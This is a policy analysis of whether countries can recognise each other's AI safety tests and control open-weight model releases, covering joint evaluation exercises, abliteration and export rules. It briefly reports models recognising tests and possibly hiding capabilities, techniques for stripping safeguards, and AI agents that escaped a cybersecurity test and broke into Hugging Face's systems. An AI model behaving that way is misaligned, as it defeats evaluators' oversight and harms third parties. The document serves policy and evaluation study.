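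Other countries would have little reason to recognise the result, since much of the test reflects Chinese political rules. The measures also do not apply to companies that develop models without offering a service to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer could have a filed chatbot at home and publish weights abroad that the filing does not cover. China and the United States can also use export controls against a model, but permission to export it does not certify that it is safe for the recipients.

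### Starting with tests and audits

In December 2026, there were almost no approvals of open-weight releases for another country to recognise. The first agreements would have to cover test results and audits, as drug regulators' first agreements did. If one country audited a developer, others could rely on that audit instead of visiting the developer themselves. Test results would help them judge a particular release if they received the results before the developer uploaded the weights.

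Another country could use a test report or an audit only if it gave more detail than most regimes now provide. A test report would have to identify the exact weights, for example by their digital fingerprint, and state which protections were active and whether the testers had retrained the model. An audit would need a published scope and a date. The authority could pass confidential parts of either abroad only with the developer's permission or under a legal duty.

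Country B would also need a decision of its own to apply the findings to. The British institute currently has no power to stop a release, however good the test report, and the European Commission can order a withdrawal only after the model has reached the market. Most governments don't decide whether open weights can be released, so they could use a foreign finding to prepare for a release but not to prevent it.

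## Can one country trust another's AI safety tests?

A country can rely on another's test only if a competent laboratory at home would have got much the same result. Engineers have had more than a century to make tests of steel beams that consistent. Government AI institutes began comparing their methods in 2024, and in their first joint exercise three of them each got a different score for the same model.

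### Three things that make a test transferable

To test structural steel, a laboratory pulls a sample until it breaks and records the force. Another country can use the figure for three reasons. First, a published standard fixes the method, including the shape of the sample and the speed of the pull. Second, the laboratory reports how far its figure could be from the true one. Third, an outside body has accredited the laboratory after checking its staff, equipment and procedures and finding it competent to do this kind of test.

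Factory inspections are less exact, but drug inspectors in Europe and the PIC/S countries use practically the same guide, so a regulator abroad at least knows what the inspectors were looking for.

AI evaluations are weak on all three points.

| Condition | Steel test | AI safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed method | A standard sets out each step | Testers choose their own prompts, tools and budgets |
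| Known error | The laboratory states its uncertainty | Testers can estimate the error due to chance, but not what they would have found with more effort |
| Accredited laboratory | Assessors check it regularly | Government institutes have no common accreditation |

Governments have started working on the method together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They completed their first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an article by the UK's AI Security Institute. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers only tests that software can run and mark. An earlier list from the network, announced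 in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, included open questions as well as agreed practices.

### Why the same model gets different scores

Suppose a model completes a simulated cyberattack one time in five. A tester who gives it one try at each attack will report a success rate of about 20 per cent, while one who allows ten tries and counts any success will report about 89 per cent. This is because the chance of ten independent failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the higher one is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one if the first failure would raise the alarm.

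The number of tries is only one of the choices a tester makes. Others include:

- **Prompts.** A model may do better with worked examples, or with an instruction to reason step by step.
- **Tools.** A model that can run its own programs can find out whether an idea works before it answers.
- **Computing budget.** Long chains of reasoning cost money, and a cap may stop the model just before it succeeds.
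- **Effort.** A team that spends weeks studying why a model fails, and improving the set-up, usually gets more out of it than a team with an afternoon. Specialists call this work elicitation.

A hurried test of dangerous capabilities tends to make a model look safer than it is, because most shortcuts lower the score. Hurried tests may be getting more common. Some testers said they had far less time with models before release, and computing costs were rising, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Scores can also be too high, for example if the test questions were in the model's training data.

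### What the joint exercises found

The best evidence of how well AI test results transfer comes from three joint exercises run by the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name in late 2025.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
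| February 2025 | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both open-weight | More than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, to see whether safeguards held; some cybersecurity tasks |
| July 2025 | The same nine | A mix of open-weight and closed models | Fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages; hacking puzzles |

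The first exercise is the most useful for recognition because three institutes ran the same tests on the same model. Its report (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes two disagreements.

On the mathematics test, the American institute measured 96.4 per cent, the British one 94.8 and Singapore's 89.9. The three teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and cut off its reasoning at different lengths, which they could not have learned from the scores alone. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

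No such fault explained the gap on the reading test. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions.

| Institute | Score on the reading test |
|---|---|
| United States | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

The British and American scores were more than nine points apart, but each institute stated a margin of error of less than half a point. Those margins accounted only for chance, and most of the difference came from elicitation. If this had been a test of a dangerous skill, and both countries had banned models that scored above 80, the United States would have blocked the release and Britain would have allowed it.

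The second exercise tested how models behave in different languages. Vij, Baek and colleagues describe it in full in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The United States did not take part in this exercise or the next.

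The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports partly reassuring results. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open-weight models 40 professional-level hacking puzzles and 79 easier ones. Removing one tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. One model used up its budget in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at the hard puzzles, but it did hardly any better when the testers doubled the budget. However, these models were too weak for most of the hard puzzles, and a stronger one might have benefited from the larger budget.

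Other results were less stable. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, and the other model had similarly mixed results on 39. The test itself caused some failures. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Signs of a faulty test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, appeared in 40 per cent of one model's failures on the easier set and 13 per cent of the other's.

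Even the written report contains an error. Its statistical analysis found that Model E did worse as testers increased the randomness of its answers, while Model F hardly changed, but the two are swapped in its recommendations. A foreign official who read only the recommendations would probably have recorded the wrong model as the one affected by randomness.

Marking the answers was difficult too. Institutes often use a second AI model as the judge, because people are slow and expensive. In the fraud and privacy tests, the two AI judges disagreed with human markers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient than the human markers. In one case, they classed the task of moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

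A model can also score well on a safety test because it lacks the ability to carry out a harmful instruction. When testers hid malicious instructions in otherwise innocent tasks, both models got better safety scores in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that this was only because the models were less able to follow the hidden instructions in Farsi, and it expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

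Some models also noticed the simulation, at least seven times in the English tests. In some of these cases, the model did the harmful task while warning against doing it in the real world. Newer models increasingly recognise tests, a trend that UK AISI discusses in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Unlike a steel bar, which breaks at the same load in or out of a laboratory, a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere or hide what it can do, which makes country A's result a poor guide for country B. Even without such behaviour, AI tests often fail to predict performance in real use, as Tiedrich (2026) points out in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

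### Who gets to see the model and the test

The closest cooperation so far has been between the United States and the United Kingdom. In late 2024 their AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. The institutes ran separate, complementary tests covering biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and published joint reports. Neither government agreed to be bound by the other's findings.

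This kind of access can disappear quickly. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share unreleased models with Britain's institute. It then reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited by Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. British testers had the same skills before and after the request, so a recognition agreement would need to guarantee access as well as competence. Otherwise country A could exclude B's testers whenever it wanted a release to go smoothly.

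Classified tests are a harder problem. The US government's hacking tests for its voluntary review are classified, so a partner without clearance would have to trust the verdict without checking the questions, the scoring or the effort behind it. Britain and Canada plan to share sensitive reports on AI through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Those channels could also carry classified test results, but they would exclude France, Japan and Kenya.

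Publishing test questions lets developers train models on them, and publishing a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help the wrong people. But keeping questions secret does not always make a test more accurate. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI developers and customers. Withholding the questions brought scores closer to customers' real satisfaction on most tests but moved them further away on a few. The paper offers the simulation as a source of hypotheses. A sensible compromise would be to share the questions with partner authorities but not with developers.

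South Korea's AI safety institute had kept its test results private since it opened in November 2024, but in June 2026 it decided to publish them gradually, including those for open models (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*). The country also hopes to test models for others. *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026) describes how a third country or an international body could examine American and Chinese systems if the two powers can't examine each other's. A neutral tester would help with distrust, but it would still need access to the models, which neither power has promised.

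### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) in Paris on 9 November 2026. It addresses much of this question.

| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

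The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. They also agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository for them. A standard format would have made the disagreements of 2024 easier to spot if it had included settings and logs as well as scores.

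The promise has a large exception for sensitive findings. The findings that matter most for an open-weight release, such as how far a model can help someone make a biological weapon, are the ones governments are most likely to call sensitive. The declaration leaves open who decides what is sensitive, and it doesn't oblige any country to accept another's findings.

The developers acknowledge that open weights carry a risk of "the removal or circumvention of safeguards, including abliteration". Abliteration finds the pattern in a model's calculations associated with refusing a request, then edits the weights to suppress it. The developers also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety. They do not promise to test whether a model resists abliteration before they publish it, or to withhold one that fails.

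Only four of the network's ten members signed: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States and China did not, and neither did Moonshot, Alibaba or Meta, whose open-weight models any recognition scheme would have to deal with.

### What accreditation could add

Other industries can trust a distant laboratory without visiting it. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets out what a competent testing laboratory needs, including impartiality, trained staff, validated methods, good records and an estimate of uncertainty. National accreditation bodies check laboratories against it. Under an arrangement signed in 2000 through the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), these bodies assess one another and accept each other's accreditations.

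Country B would then trust its own accreditation body, which has helped to assess country A's. Country A's body has in turn assessed the laboratory. Ten countries would not each have to assess the other nine, which would take 90 separate assessments. The arrangement is between accreditation bodies, so governments would still have to decide whether to accept the laboratories' reports.

Accreditation includes comparisons in which several laboratories test the same sample, much as the three institutes did in 2024. AI is unusually well suited to this because every laboratory can receive an identical copy of the weights. An organiser could also train a model to conceal a skill and see which laboratories find it. This would measure, at least roughly, the error that the margins in the 2024 exercise did not include.

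But accreditation shows only that a laboratory carries out a particular method competently, not that the method is useful. AI testing also lacks settled methods that laboratories could be accredited to use. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI hopes to develop good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". The British-Canadian partnership of October 2026 mentions standards "to enable recognition" of security practices, but not of test results.

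An AI laboratory also has to be secure, because its tests can cause harm. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after agents in a British hacking test acted against real people. It restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered the tests' design. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September. Before handing over an unreleased model, a developer will want to know that the laboratory can contain it and keep its weights from leaking.

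### Testing what others could turn the model into

Since the most dangerous users of an open-weight model will change it first, country A's tests are worth little to B unless the testers have tried to do the same. They would need to:

1. run the model without any filters outside it;
2. remove its refusals, by abliteration or by retraining it on examples of harmful requests and answers;
3. retrain it on material that could improve a dangerous skill, such as hacking exercises or biology papers;
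4. give it good tools, many attempts and a large computing budget;
5. record how much time, money and expertise each step took.

OpenAI did something similar before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared the result with its own closed models. But a developer that runs this test itself has an interest in stopping early.

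Even a good test of this kind goes out of date. A year later, someone may find a cheaper way to retrain the model, or may combine it with tools that did not exist when it was tested. Country A could tighten its threshold to leave a margin for this, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

With open weights, any laboratory with enough computing power can check another's work. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their hacking skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It ran these tests after the weights were public, when it could only warn people. To check country A's results before publication, country B's testers would need early access to the weights or permission to retrain the model on secure machines in country A.

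### What countries could recognise now

A country can rely on another's evidence that a model is dangerous much more than on its evidence that a model is safe. If country A's testers got a model to carry out a serious attack, country B can read the log and repeat the attempt. If A's testers failed, the model may be incapable of the attack, or they may have given up too soon.

| Finding by country A | Could B recognise it now? | Reason |
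|---|---|---|
| These are the weights we tested | Yes | B can compare the digital fingerprints |
| The model completed this dangerous task | Yes, with the full log | B can repeat the attempt |
| We removed the safeguards in two days for $500 | Yes, with the method | An attacker could do at least as well |
| The model scored 40 per cent on this test | Only with the code, settings and logs | Small choices can move the score by several points |
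| The model is no more capable than one already public | As evidence, if A tested both in the same way | Many errors affect both models, though not always equally |
| The model passed our classified test | No, unless B's officials can inspect the test | B can't judge the method |
| The model can't do this even after retraining | No | The result depends on how hard A tried |
| The model is safe enough to publish | No | It also depends on how much risk B accepts |

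Country B could still save a good deal of work by accepting A's routine scores once it had checked the logs. It could use its own testers for the retraining attempts, where a second team is most likely to find something the first missed. Aviation authorities divide the work in a similar way when they validate a foreign aircraft.

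## Why can a country not stop open weights at its border?

Once country A approves the release of a model's weights, anyone in country B can download them the same day, whereas nobody in B can lawfully buy a medicine approved in A until B's own regulator agrees. Agreements on drugs and aircraft rely on a foreign product entering at a particular place, under a named importer. Weights can be downloaded anywhere, and no importer is named. A recognition agreement therefore gives country B less protection, and developers have little reason to want one because they can already reach users in B without its approval.

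### A drug, an airliner and a file

Suppose A has approved all three and B has doubts about each.

B keeps control of the drug and the airliner. A local firm has to import the drug and take responsibility for the shipment, and B's aviation authority has to validate the aircraft before a local airline can register it. If either proves dangerous, B can recall the drug or ground the aircraft. Recalls can be slow and incomplete, as with the contaminated syrups in The Gambia, but health workers there still kept children from drinking the bottles they collected.

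Open weights can enter B without anyone there having to consent. The developer uploads a file to a server, perhaps in a third country, and a student in B downloads it. No importer has signed for it or promised to report problems. B is better off than with a drug in one respect, because its testers can now examine the complete product, but by then it is also available to everyone else.

| | Drug | Airliner | Open weights |
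|---|---|---|---|
| Who must consent before use in B | B's drug regulator | B's aviation authority | Nobody in B |
| What B can inspect | The application, the factory and samples | The design data and each aircraft | The whole file, but before publication only if the developer allows it |
| How B learns of harm | Doctors' reports and foreign alerts | Defect reports and accident investigations | Victims or researchers happen to notice |
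| How B withdraws it | Stops imports and recalls stock | Grounds aircraft and closes its airspace | Asks websites to delete copies; private copies remain |

### Copies outlast a withdrawal

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted them a few hours later because they had skipped a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model before it was deleted and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

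The project page for Microsoft's speech generator, *VibeVoice*, says the company disabled it in September 2025 after finding that people had misused it. *vibevoice-models*, a Hugging Face page, still offers the largest version, from a copy a user had saved the day before. The page lists Microsoft's protections, including a log of users' requests, and says the copied weights preserve them. But logging depends on whoever runs the model, and Microsoft does not run the copies.

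A platform's ban can fail partly because the platform announces it in advance. In 2025 the website Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, said it would remove models that users had built to imitate real people. Its users organised an archive of the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. A government that consulted the public before banning a model would give the model's users the same warning.

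The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removing a model's weights from the main platforms as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere.

A company that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model almost at once. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received the American order that barred foreigners from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The same day, it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was shutting off both models for every customer. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time.

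In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, and that outside testers found the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the old version back. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

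Irreversibility also has a benefit for country B. Anthropic thought the June order rested on a misunderstanding, but its customers abroad still lost access to the models. If they had been running open weights on their own machines, no official in Washington could have switched the models off. A hospital in B might reasonably prefer a model that A can't take away, even though criminals could keep using it too.

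### Safeguards and warnings weaken too

The model that circulates in country B may not be the one country A approved. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that a well-equipped team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users. A drug regulator would treat an altered drug as a new product and ask for a new application, but the person who altered a model may be anonymous and live in a fourth country.

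B will also have trouble finding out when a model has caused harm. Doctors usually know which medicine a patient took, but the victim of a cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it could reconstruct what the attackers did from more than 17,000 recorded events, but could not tell whether they were running a hosted model or an open-weight one. The agents turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a cybersecurity test.

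Tse and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs, such as altered versions on public sites or abuse of similar hosted models. B could learn about a kind of misuse from these signs, but not how many people in B had the model or what they were doing with it.

### A safeguard clause with little to stop

Suppose country B signs a recognition agreement with country A and insists on a strong safeguard clause. A approves a model, the developer publishes the weights, and B's testers find a danger that A missed. B suspends recognition that day.

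B's hospitals, banks and universities would probably obey a ban, as would local companies that had planned to offer the model to customers. A criminal who had saved the file would keep using it. The ban would therefore mostly bind the people B had least reason to worry about. The file would still have arrived if B had refused to sign the agreement, so in practice A's approval takes effect in B whether or not B recognises it.

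Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that imperfect enforcement is no reason to give up on a ban, since governments ban guns and copyright infringement although some people break those laws, and that a US ban could reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies whose servers run large models. That is a fair point about the United States, where most of those companies are based, but a ban by Norway or Kenya would have much less reach. Platforms, government purchasing and export controls give B partial checkpoints, but they cannot recover a copy that someone already holds privately.

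A refusal in A, by contrast, would protect B without B doing anything, but only until a developer elsewhere published a comparable model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which examined the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release an advanced model's weights. Without one, the most permissive country with a capable developer largely decides which open-weight models reach the others. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes an American ban partly because Chinese models would continue to spread.

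### Why would a developer submit to review?

Drug and aircraft makers accept review by foreign regulators because they want to sell abroad. The White House even threatened a trade war over Canadian certificates for Gulfstream's jets. Open-weight developers can already reach Canadian users by uploading a file, so mutual recognition would not give them access to a new market. Seeking approval would still cost them money, delay their releases and carry the risk of refusal.

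Some developers publish their weights to enter foreign markets. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Zixuan Li, product director of the Chinese developer Z.ai, who said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". Such a developer would give up part of its advantage if it waited for foreign governments to approve its releases.

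The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a useful test because two foreign authorities examined the model before its weights came out. Moonshot made the model available on its own servers on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. In between, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the model's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that the model was well below the best closed models at hacking, but that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis.

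So foreign authorities can reach a finding in time. These two published theirs with four days left but had no power to act. Their main finding was fairly reassuring, so the case doesn't prove that Moonshot would have ignored a more alarming one.

Some developers accept review without being promised a market. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, the company let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled conditions, then opened it to more users through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But Z.ai chose the testers and decided when they had done enough, so it gave up much less control than it would have by submitting the model to a government that could refuse approval.

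Recognition would be worth more to a developer that also sells a hosted service or advice to businesses. A bank abroad might insist on an approved model, and that bank's government can shut a hosted service out of its market. If a developer mainly wants downloads, governments would have to offer it another reward for seeking approval, or make review compulsory in its home country.

### An attack from country C

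Even if B could somehow keep every copy of the model out of the country, a user in C could still download the weights that A approved and use them to attack a hospital in B over the internet. The hospital would never have used the model, and B's authority may never have examined it.

A dangerous medicine mostly harms the people who take it, so a country can protect its patients by keeping it out. An aircraft can hit people on the ground, but it has to enter the country's airspace first. Someone abroad can use an open-weight model to hack computers in a country that has not approved it. Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it a foothold in the network. Their simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting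 off alarms, so a well-run network would be harder to break into.

The Five Eyes governments seem to have reached a similar conclusion. They have called for organisations to prepare, and a Lawfare analysis interprets the call as a sign that they believe they can no longer limit AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

Closed models can cause harm across borders too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which had not published their weights, but OpenAI could shut them down. If the user in C is running a private copy of an open-weight model, B has to persuade C's police to find the machine.

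B therefore has a stake in A's decision to publish a model even if nobody in B wants it. Recognition agreements don't cover that interest because they only determine which of A's products may enter B. B's concern is what people elsewhere can do with the model, even if it never enters B.

### How much time does the lag give defenders?

One reply is that open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so countries have time to prepare. The best evidence on the gap in hacking ability is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also gave them ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

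GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February. On the long attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Open models therefore lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The long attack is weaker evidence because the institute had few such simulations. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

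The estimate covers only hacking. The institute does not use it to predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps it had seen. Kimi K3 did not match them in July. It reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, the strongest models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it solved a kind of long attack that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models first did so in early 2026, so the lag on that test was again about half a year.

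An organisation can repair known flaws in a few months if it is quick, has good staff and can use the best closed models, which show defenders what open models will soon be able to do. B's defenders can lose that access, as foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did in June. The country where the closed models are made therefore partly controls how much time the lag gives other countries.

### Does the hardware keep the models out of reach?

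Running Kimi K3 takes a server with eight Nvidia B300 processors, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from Vast.ai. Few people could afford to buy such a server, but Vast.ai rents them out and charges only for the time used.

Operating costs are no great obstacle either. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one run at its simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far.

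Hardware limits who can use the largest models, but it doesn't give B a way to block them, because an attacker can rent the necessary server in another country. Smaller models run on personal devices and will probably keep improving.

### When the defender needs an open model

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. This required sending them real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company's systems.

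If country B had blocked GLM-5.2, a company there would have lost this option in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face has a business interest in defending open models, but it says explicitly that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could meet part of the need by giving verified investigators a version with looser filters, but they couldn't easily let a company keep its sensitive data in-house.

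This incident means that B should consider the harm of refusing a model as well as the danger of admitting it, much as a drug regulator considers the patients who go without a medicine. But one incident can't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers.

### What does one more release add?

The danger from a release often exists already, though most of the argument so far has treated it as new. If anyone can download three models that are equally good at hacking, a fourth changes little, and B would waste its effort fighting it. Specialists use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what available models already make possible.

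For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. On this evidence, publishing gpt-oss-120b added little to what people could already download.

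Comparing a new open model with a closed one gives much weaker evidence that the release adds little risk. A closed model's owner still controls how people use it. Publishing an equally capable open model gives up that control, so it can add considerable risk without adding any capability. A reviewer who wants a reassuring answer can make almost any open model look harmless by comparing it with the best closed model.

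How capable Kimi K3 looks depends on which model it is compared with. It was unimpressive next to the best closed models, but it scored 32 per cent on the browser test, up from 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at hacking. It also got six steps further than GLM-5.2 through the simulated attack and finished it once, which only four closed models had done in earlier tests. GLM-5.2 is the better comparison for country B, because country B has to deal with what attackers can download.

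Small increases in risk also add up. If each new model made some kind of attack 5 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous model did, a reviewer might fairly call each increase negligible, but after ten releases the success rate would be 63 per cent higher. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the total has shifted the threshold for release. B would have to track that total itself, because each of A's approvals covers only one model and the releases may come from several countries.

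## Where could an open-weight release still be stopped?

Country B cannot stop a file at its border, so it depends on checkpoints elsewhere. Some come before publication, and others apply to the companies that store the file, rent out machines to run it or use it in their products.

| Checkpoint | Who controls it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Release or export licence | The developer's home state | Before publication |
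| Hosting site | A private platform and the state where it is based | At the upload and afterwards |
| Cloud service | The company that rents out the servers | When a customer wants to run the model |
| Public purchasing and infrastructure rules | Each country for itself | After publication |
| Liability | Courts | After harm, though developers may take the risk into account earlier |

### China's draft of October 2026

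Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so China is the most important home state. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the list of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

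A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions, according to the Chinese magazine 南风窗 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported the same three conditions from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Training data can also bring a model of any size under the rules. Chinese rules class some data as "important" and a smaller, more sensitive part as "core". A model trained on important data would need a licence, and one trained on core data could not leave the country.

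Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten, so the ranking test would cover a strong model that its developer had kept just under the size limit. But the test would make the rule unpredictable, because a model's rank depends on who compiles the ranking and on what competitors released that month.

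None of these conditions measures how dangerous a model is. The draft does ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and it restricts technology that helps find software flaws, but neither entry clearly covers a general-purpose model that is good at both. A safety authority in country B would want to know what the model can do after retraining, which its size and rank don't show.

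### Does publishing weights count as an export?

Under the Chinese draft, an open-weight release would need an export licence, but the licence would be automatic. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the rules apply when restricted technology moves from China to a place abroad. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines therefore counts as an export, but offering it through an app, website or API does not, because the weights stay on the company's servers.

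The spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the exports that would get an automatic licence, so in most cases a company could report a release and go ahead at once. The rules would not cover technology that is already public. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between past open releases, which are exempt, and future ones, which qualify for the automatic licence.

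The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. A temporary rule took effect on the day of the announcement and runs until the revised list comes into force. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must register with the commerce ministry if it is:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad;
- licensing it for use abroad;
- passing into foreign ownership or control.

The ministry can add other cases by notice. The company must name the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected price. A public upload has no specific recipient or destination, and usually no price, so the form suits a sale to one customer better than an open release. Officials still seem to apply it to such releases. According to Stan, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither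 company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

The temporary rule has not stopped large releases. Moonshot published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, about three weeks after the announcement and roughly when it had promised to.

### Would Beijing ever refuse a release?

Under these rules China would learn about each major open release shortly before it happened, and could later make the automatic licence conditional. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) likewise argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of open models, though it is not doing so.

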